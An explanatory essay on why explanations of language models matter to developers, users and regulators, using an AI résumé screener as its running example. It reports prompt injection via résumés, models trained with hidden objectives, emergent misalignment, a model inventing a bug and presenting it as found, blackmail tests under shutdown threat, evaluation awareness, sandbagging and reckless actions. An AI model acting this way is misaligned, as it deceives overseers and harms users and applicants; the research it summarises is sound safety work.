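# Why explanations of language models matter to developers, users and regulators, and how the aims conflict

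## What is an explanation of a language model, and who wants one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text. An explanation of an LLM is an answer to why it gave a particular output, or why it behaves as it does in general. Researchers call the field that seeks these explanations interpretability or explainable AI, and they have never agreed on how the two terms differ. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) divides an explanation into extracting an insight into how the system works and communicating it to a particular audience in terms that audience understands. Communication causes much of the difficulty, because an answer that satisfies an engineer can be useless to a person the system has turned down.

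Suppose a company hiring a data analyst receives 200 applications and uses a language model to score each one from 0 to 100. One candidate's application shows six years of experience and an eighteen-month gap between jobs, and mentions her college's alumni network. The model gives her 41, which ranks her 163rd, and adds a note that her database experience is limited. The recruiter interviews the top ten applicants, and she receives a form rejection letter.

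The developer of the screening tool wants to know what produced the 41 and whether the same thing will happen to other applicants. The recruiter only wants to know whether to rely on the ranking or open the file. The candidate wants to know what counted against her, whether that was fair, and what she can do about it. A public authority that supervises hiring tools cares less about her file than about the whole pool of applicants. It wants to know whether the tool treats comparable groups alike and who is responsible if it does not.

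The company's safety team is looking at the people ranked above her, because applicants can embed instructions to an AI screener in a résumé. The team wants a signal that a guardrail (a mechanism that detects, blocks or escalates unsafe requests, outputs or actions) can act on before the recruiter sees the list. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found that embedded requests could succeed about 96% of the time. Marking off résumé text from the rules and permissions in the prompt could cut that to below 6%, though the benefit varied by model.

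In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) sorted the stakeholders in an AI system into users, developers, affected parties, regulators and "deployers", who decide where to use a system. Their examples include hiring managers as users and job applicants as affected parties. They drew on more than 100 publications to list what each class wants. Developers want to verify that the system works as intended, users want to trust it to the right degree, and affected parties want to be treated fairly. Deployers want people to accept the system and want it to comply with the law, while regulators want to know whom to hold accountable. Most of those publications claimed that explanations serve these aims without testing it. The scheme, which Langer and colleagues say is not exhaustive, has no separate class for safety teams.

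They also distinguish between whether a system is fair and whether a person can tell that it is. An explanation mostly helps with telling. If the candidate learns that she didn't get the interview because of the gap in her employment, she knows more about the tool, but her knowing doesn't change how fair it is.

The company and the rejected candidate also want different things from an explanation. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a hiring company that explains a rejection to show its commitment to transparency and fairness and to gain applicants' trust. The candidate may want grounds for a challenge, and a letter that wins her trust may not give her any. She is also badly placed to ask for more because, unlike the recruiter, she can't type a follow-up question into the tool. She is an example of what *Reflections and New Directions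 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls "indirect stakeholders", who feel the effects of a model without ever using it.

Liao and Vaughan (2023) argue in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps a particular person reach a particular goal. They distinguish a functional understanding, of what a system can do and where it fails, from a mechanistic one, of how it works inside. The recruiter can do much of what they need with a functional understanding. A developer looking for a fault often also needs a mechanistic one, which is much harder to provide.

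### How the model arrives at a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This loop produces both the score of 41 and the note about databases.

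A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that govern its computation, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Further training and written instructions then steer it towards tasks such as scoring résumés. As the model processes a résumé, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Many models also write working text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Every later token, including the score, depends on that text.

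In an older screening program, a programmer might have written a rule that subtracts ten points for an employment gap of more than a year, and an auditor could have found that line. A language model's code has no such line. It multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, using the same instructions whether the model is scoring applicants or writing poems. How the model treats employment gaps depends on its weights, but nobody deliberately wrote that treatment into them, and it can't simply be read from them. Liao and Vaughan wrote in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of the knowledge in a model or of the reasoning behind an output. They also noted that the firm that builds an application often has access to the model only through an interface that passes text in and out, so it cannot inspect the weights or activations.

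### The kinds of explanation

What researchers and companies do have is a set of partial explanations, each of which catches something different about the candidate's 41.

**Input attribution** assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. The most direct method is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the developer changes the dates to remove the employment gap, and the score rises from 41 to 58. Changing only the alumni network to that of another college raises it from 41 to 44. On this résumé, with this prompt, the gap is worth 17 points and the college 3. Other methods trace influence backwards through the model's calculations, or fit a simple model that approximates the original model's behaviour around a single input, as the popular software packages LIME and SHAP do. All of these methods are awkward to use on text. Calderon and Reichart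 point out that a separate score for every token in a long document can overwhelm an ordinary reader, and they suggest scoring broader concepts, such as "employment gap".

Attribution doesn't show whether the model treats the college as a sign of academic quality or of race. An **internal explanation**, a description of the model's own computations, can help here. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran models on synthetic texts about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages was a "direction" in the activations that tracked race or gender. While a model screened real résumés, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, which neutralised the signal.

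Karvonen and Marks had found that realistic details in the prompt, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, could produce gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The edit brought the gaps below 2.5% in every case and typically below 1%. College affiliation alone could also produce a racial gap on anonymised résumés. They acknowledge that a college signals prestige and region as well as race, but the edit aimed at race shrank this gap too, which is decent evidence that race was part of the cause. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, would have given weaker evidence, because it can show that information about race is present in the model without showing that the model uses it.

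A **self-explanation** is the account a model writes of its own output. The recruiter asks why the candidate scored low, and the model writes that her database experience is limited. Such an account is easy to get and reads well. But it comes from the same next-token loop as the score, and nothing in that loop guarantees that the account describes what produced the score. Researchers have shown that self-explanations can be wrong about what produced an output.

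The **reasoning trace** is somewhat more plausibly part of the process that produces the score, because the model generates it first and the score depends on it. The trace for our candidate might list the job requirements, compare them with her history and end with a score of 41. It can still omit something that mattered. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found neutral-sounding reasoning accompanying biased decisions. Many products show users only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace.

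With **cited sources**, the tool links its note to the two lines of the résumé that mention databases and to the requirement in the job advertisement. The recruiter can check the claim in half a minute. The links do not show how, or even whether, the model used those lines.

**Documentation** covers the system as a whole. A common format is the model card, a standard summary of a model's training data, intended uses and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. Documentation for a hiring tool has to cover more than the model. Roy and colleagues describe a design that also specifies the job requirements, the screening rules, who may grant an exception, and a record of each assessment.

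The supervising authority needs documentation most, because some faults are invisible in any single file. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates by between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. The older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas the newer models favoured women or showed no gap. Nobody could detect a three-point difference by reading one candidate's explanation, even an honest one. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias linked to names in the four models they tested, whereas Karvonen and Marks could provoke a bias of 12% with realistic prompts. The studies used different models and set-ups, so they do not directly contradict one another, but together they give an authority good reason to ask for tests of the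 tool as this company configured it.

### Explaining the process and justifying the answer

"Why did the model give her 41?" can be a question about how the model produced the score or a request for a justification, and people confuse the two without noticing. Suppose the note is accurate and she has only a year of database work. The recruiter can confirm that and may reasonably conclude that a low score was right. But if the score was low mainly because of her employment gap, the note is a fair justification that misdescribes how the model produced the score. Similarly, the developer's finding that the gap lowered her score by 17 points may be true of the model without being a reason to think she deserved to lose them.

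Roy and colleagues checked whether a model's stated reasons agreed with the résumé, the decision and the permissions in force. They note that such agreement does not establish what happened inside the model. Even by this easier standard, the model's justifications often did not match its decisions.

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), where NLP stands for natural language processing. An explanation is **faithful** if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and **plausible** if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either without being the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In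 the hiring case the damage is smaller. The candidate believes the note, spends a year on a database course, applies again and loses the same 17 points.

People can tell by reading an explanation whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. To judge that, they would already have to know how the model reached its output, in which case they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervening, for example by erasing the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

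An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the right answers more often and perform better, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model decided. A recruiter might be content with such a system, but a developer who relied on it would fix the wrong thing, and a rejected candidate would contest the wrong reason. How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation.

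Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation only approximates the model's process, so it loses information and will differ from that process on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Evidence that needs differ

In a 2025 paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, Calderon and Reichart searched a decade of research for signs that different people need different explanations. They retrieved 14,676 papers from an academic search engine and had an LLM read the titles and abstracts. The LLM kept 2,009 that applied or discussed interpretability methods for text, and labelled each by field and method. One of the two researchers then checked 100 papers by hand and found that 96% of those the LLM had kept were relevant and more than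 90% of the labels for each property were correct.

The table shows the percentage of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used each of several main methods. "Textual explanations" covers self-explanations and reasoning traces, and "mechanistic interpretability" is the study of a model's internal components.

| Method | NLP papers without LLMs | NLP papers with LLMs | Other fields without LLMs | Other fields with LLMs |
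|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution (except LIME and SHAP) | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Probing | 11.4 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Textual explanations | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |

Outside language-processing research, mechanistic work is rare, and almost half of the papers that use LLMs rely on what the model writes about itself. Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who do not build models care less about how they work internally. That may be true, but convenience, the second reason they offer, seems at least as strong. LIME and SHAP come as well-documented software, and a textual explanation takes one prompt. A doctor who never uses an explanation of a model's internals may not need one, or may have no practical way to get one.

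The differences between fields are harder to attribute to convenience. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers explained individual decisions, as one would expect when patients and therapists want to understand a single case. In neuroscience only 25% did, and most of the others used probing to compare models' activations with brain activity. But researchers wrote all of these papers, so counting them provides little evidence about what recruiters want from an explanation, and none about what rejected applicants want.

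*Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people in ten private organisations, including developers, designers, product managers, legal and risk staff, and end users. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average and covered each person's work and worries about harm before turning to explainability and transparency. The most common need, which 53% raised, was information about the decisions behind a model's design. The second, which 47% raised, was the system's rationale for an output. In addition, 24% mentioned a basic account of what an LLM is, and 20% wanted an output explained through the input and other information the model had used. Only 2% mentioned measures of fairness.

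People's answers varied with their roles. Developers and quality assessors wanted technical details to help them choose and debug a model. Product managers and designers talked about what to disclose to customers or to an ethics board, sometimes to win them over. End users wanted to know who had made the model, to help them judge whether they could trust it.

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional network and were reporting early results at a workshop. More importantly here, every participant developed or used LLMs, so nobody answered as the rejected candidate. The very small figure for fairness might have been quite different if somebody had.

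Balayn and colleagues doubt that interviews like these can decide what companies ought to disclose. Many kinds of information that earlier research had identified as important never came up in the 71 interviews. One participant thought that a transparent system would necessarily produce fair outputs. Several people who deploy AI systems admitted that they did not know what harms the systems might cause, and so could not ask for the relevant information. For example, a recruiter who has never heard of instructions hidden in résumés will not ask whether the tool checks for them.

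## How do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

A developer may find that a hiring tool took 17 points off a candidate's score for a gap in her employment. They still have to find out what inside the model produces the penalty, how many other applicants it affects, and how to remove it without making something else worse. Developers do this by repeatedly testing and repairing the model, and explanations help with some steps much more than with others.

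### The debugging cycle

The cycle begins when somebody notices a failure and measures it. Suppose the developer takes 500 old applications with employment gaps, fills in the gaps and finds that scores rise by 12 points on average. The developer then looks for an internal cause by comparing the model's activations on the two versions of each application. The comparison gives a direction that tracks the gap, and the developer guesses that gaps lower scores through this direction.

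Third, the developer intervenes by removing the direction from the model's activations while it scores a fresh batch of résumés with gaps. If the guess is right, those scores should rise by about 12 points and the scores of applicants without gaps should hardly change. If both predictions come true, the developer can make a lasting change, for example by adding training examples that treat people with gaps fairly. Karvonen and Marks used the removal itself as the repair. Finally, the developer retests the tool on new cases. These should include applicants who describe a gap in words, such as two years spent caring for a parent, because a repair may work only on the form in which the fault first appeared.

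An intervention gives stronger evidence than a correlation. If the developer knew only that the direction is active on every résumé with a gap, they couldn't tell whether the gap lowers the score. The direction might also be active for older applicants or people who have moved between countries, and the model might be marking them down for that instead. Or the model might not use the direction at all, which is also possible for anything a probe finds. When the developer edits the activations and keeps the résumé, prompt and weights the same, a consistent change in the scores must come from the edit.

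Interventions can still mislead. Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction damages its output, so careful experimenters limit the push and check that the model still writes coherently. A direction that produces a fault when researchers add it may also not be what normally causes the fault. It helps to add the direction to a model without the fault to see whether the fault appears, and to remove it from a faulty model to see whether the fault goes away. Even then, the fault may have a second cause that nobody has looked for.

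Many developers use explanation tools that only score the input, so they have no cause inside the model to test. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who had worked with explanation methods for text. One was an engineer who matched résumés to jobs and wanted to debug the model. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. All of them used input attribution, mainly SHAP and LIME. They complained that these methods were slow, needed a lot of memory and were infeasible on large language models, and that there was no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

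The 73% figure comes from a small group of people judging older tools. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 people and interviewed 15, five of whom worked at universities. The interviews ran from December 2023 to September 2024, and most of the uses people described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech. We can infer little from their dissatisfaction about internal explanations of the largest models, which mostly come from the companies that build those models.

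### The personas behind bad advice

One such company, OpenAI, went through most of the cycle with a strange fault in 2025. Other researchers had fine-tuned its model GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code, and found that this made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the failure in a measurable form. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on one kind of answer. Then they asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and had a grader model count the replies that showed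 an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

To find an internal cause, Wang and colleagues used a **sparse autoencoder**, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a few features from a very long list. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The team ranked this autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after the bad fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, and kept the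 ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm, including bad advice given as a joke. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. In both cases, the researchers limited the strength of the change so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

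The researchers' explanation is that the model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Training on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes wrong answers more likely, including imitating a villain, and the model then behaves like a villain in other ways too. Some of the reasoning traces fit this account. When the researchers rewarded another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for bad answers, its traces sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

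The repair was much simpler than the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the copy that had learned from insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and only one ambiguous answer remained as a sign of misalignment. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%. They did not edit the toxic persona feature, and a developer who had never heard of it might well have tried the same repair. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level by the end of the run. The copy repaired with health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code.

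The explanation was more useful for detecting faults. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data reached 25% of the health set or 75% of the code set. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, although it was more deceptive on other tests. A developer who saw the feature become more active would have good reason to inspect the training data. But a model with 5% bad data may never misbehave, so the developer would also need to know how often the feature becomes more active in models that don't go on to misbehave.

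Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew the fault, a grader could spot it without much sampling, and the fine-tuning that caused it was short and narrow, so the features that changed were likely to stand out. They report that the autoencoder got them to an answer faster than simpler methods would have, but this is an impression they did not measure.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the steering results with a similar search on four models whose weights are public. Steering single features made up to 62% of a healthy model's answers misaligned, and it brought misaligned models back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning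 models on those documents did not reliably produce the fault, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same content did. A developer who deleted the villain stories from the fine-tuning data could therefore have left the problem in place.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning both shifts the model towards a darker character and weakens its ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, the toxic persona feature can be a real cause of the misalignment and still leave much of it unexplained.

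### Looking for a fault nobody has named

The researchers in the persona study knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the harder case, where investigators don't know. They trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit those biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

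Four teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing what its creators had put there. Some could only send the model text and read its replies (black-box access), while others could also inspect its internals (white-box access). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the teams found the hidden objective. This shows that a blind audit can work, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again.

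The same model was later used to test a newer tool, the "Jacobian lens". Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates the activations in the middle of a model's computation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

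For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change to the activations at one point in a text would alter the model's final-layer activations there and at every later point. They average these effects over a thousand prompts, which leaves what the activations tend to make the model say in general and removes most of what is peculiar to one prompt. The result is a matrix J for each layer. If h stands for the activations at some point and W for the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, then

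lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where "norm" rescales the numbers as the model itself does and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the list is the reading.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective and to a comparison model without it, just as each began to answer. The words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 for the first model, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for the second. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older method that leaves out the correction J. But the researchers knew which two words to count because they already knew the objective. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to recognize that the two words mattered in a list dominated by words like "assistant" and "chat".

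A second experiment shows how such readings can help identify the stage of training that introduced a fault. The researchers compared four versions of one model: a clean version and three from successive stages of training that taught it to cheat on coding tasks and then partly corrected the problem. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the clean version's readings but already common in the first of the other three, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised on coding tasks. That practice made the words more common, and later safety training made them less common but did not eliminate them.

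Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to intervene on a model's activations in a test for blackmail. In the test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. With ordinary sampling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it wrote in 71% of them that the situation was a test, and its lens readings contained "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for these and related words from the activations and ran the scenario again. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

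This is good evidence that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good conduct. It wasn't the only one, since the edited model still declined in 93% of the runs, usually on ethical grounds. The edited model also differs slightly from the one a company would release, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would commit blackmail in a real office. The lens also misses most concepts that take more than one token to express, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour the model has practised enough might not pass through the activations that the lens can read.

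### Have internal explanations changed any decisions?

Anthropic also uses internal explanations in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it experimented with sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another on a given prompt) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of the methods used on the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

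Gurnee and colleagues describe several cases from the Opus 4.6 tests. In one, a user asked the model to find a bug in some software. When the model failed to find one, it inserted a bug and presented that as its discovery. The lens reading contained "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add". Anyone who read the transcript could see that the bug was invented, but the lens reading also suggests that the model invented it deliberately. This is useful because a developer would use different training to correct deliberate fabrication than to correct an honest mistake.

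The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 draws a similar conclusion about a released model. Anthropic reports that behavioural tests found the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Internal analyses made these actions look worse, because they indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive".

In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to how models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) of 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

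A worrying internal finding may not always delay a release. According to the website AllThings.How, Anthropic found that suppressing one model's internal signs of recognising a test increased its deceptive behaviour more than it did in earlier models, and released the model before fully resolving the question. This account is second-hand and deserves caution.

No company in these cases said that an internal explanation had made it stop a release or retrain a model. Companies don't publish most of their decisions, so this is weak evidence that it never happens. The nearest thing to a change in training is an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They argued that if a model reasons silently with the same activations it would use to speak, then training what it would say on reflection should also change what it does when nobody asks it to reflect. They trained a model to state ethical principles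 when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its lens readings, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the corresponding directions. The explanation suggested a repair that worked as predicted, although the researchers were testing a theory rather than fixing a faulty product.

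### Would ordinary testing find the same faults?

A sceptical developer could object that a good set of test questions would reveal the same things as explanations with less effort. The best direct comparison gives this objection considerable support.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens of its own and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, and it had 16 attempts at each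 model with each set of tools.

The table shows how often it succeeded with some of those sets. In the rows marked "with a helper", a second model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0 |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2 |
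| Chat, and writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Chat, and any one of those three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Chat, and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best results all came from tools that don't use the model's internals. Internal tools helped with some models and hurt with others. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. With the stronger training, the investigator did between three and four percentage points worse with internal tools than without them.

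One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool surfaced features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask the right questions. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14, but with two of the black-box techniques that used a helper, it succeeded in 15 each.

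The internal tools often revealed the right clue, but the investigator failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering the models towards honesty did harm because it produced false confessions of misconduct, which the investigator then pursued. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may make better use of the same tools.

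These results don't settle the objection. The study compared success rates rather than total costs, so the claim that black-box testing is cheaper remains a guess, though a plausible one, since a developer can send a model more prompts without special access to it. The faults were also artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results on implanted behaviours vary with how researchers train the models, and that nobody knows whether they carry over to faults that arise naturally. In another auditing exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. None of these studies compares how well two teams repair the same faulty model, one with internal explanations and one without. The evidence that explanations lead to safer or more accurate models is therefore weaker than the evidence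 that they can help find faults.

Another reply is that testing finds many faults, but a clean result may not show that there are none. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that black-box methods can only show that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it, whereas a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure is absent. The blackmail experiment supports the first half of the argument, because something went undetected in 180 clean runs. The second half requires a thorough understanding, which no internal explanation described so far comes close to providing. The lens and the autoencoder identify parts of a computation but leave most of it unexplained.

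For now, a developer with a limited budget would probably do best to start with varied black-box tests. Tools that examine a model's internals make most sense when the model may be detecting the tests, or when the right fix depends on the cause of the failure.

### Training models that are easier to understand

Another way to understand a model thoroughly is to build one that is simpler inside. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each part connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated computations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

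The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task while the other parts were frozen at their average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers froze the circuit instead and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that each circuit was necessary for its task as well as sufficient.

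The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One part is active wherever a quotation begins, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. To close the quotation, a later part copies the type of the opening mark.

A second circuit led the researchers to a fault they had not seen. In Python a list goes in square brackets, and a list inside a list needs two closing brackets. The model set the number of closing brackets by detecting opening brackets and averaging over all the text so far. From this the researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model write too few closing brackets, and that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment would make it write too many. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability. Debugging usually starts with a failure, but here the explanation came first and gave the developers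 specific new cases to test.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, makes the model easier to understand but worse at predicting text. A larger model can improve on both counts, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It concerned them most in medicine and law, where they needed both performance and explanations.

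Finding these explanations also takes considerable labour. Three of the simplest circuits each took a researcher about a day, and the explanations of more complex tasks were less tidy. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some hope of automating the work, because it reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in a sparse model can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This makes sparse models easier to understand, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train them.

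Gao and colleagues therefore hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a piece of text, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. A similar change on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest that developers might one day build sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, and that this would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

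## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

A developer who doubts an explanation can intervene on the model to test it, but a user can't. The recruiter in the hiring example has only the score, the note and perhaps a minute to decide whether to open the file. The recruiter needs the note to help them notice when the model is wrong.

Appropriate reliance is a better goal for an explanation than increased trust, which companies may favor because they want people to accept the AI systems they deploy. **Appropriate reliance** means accepting a model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is **overreliance**, and rejecting a right one is **underreliance**. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants and is right about 60 of them. A recruiter who trusts it completely will accept 40 wrong assessments, and one who ignores it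 will lose the benefit of 60 right ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses "utility" for how well an explanation helps people reach a goal such as appropriate reliance, and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

### Why trust is a poor measure

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. People can rely on a system more than they trust it because they also use it to save time or effort. For example, most of the software engineers covered in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) said they would not put a model's code into a live product without human review, yet many of them regularly relied on language models for support.

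Users' confidence can be a misleading measure of whether an AI's explanations help them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. Each student first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the picture. The students could change their answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

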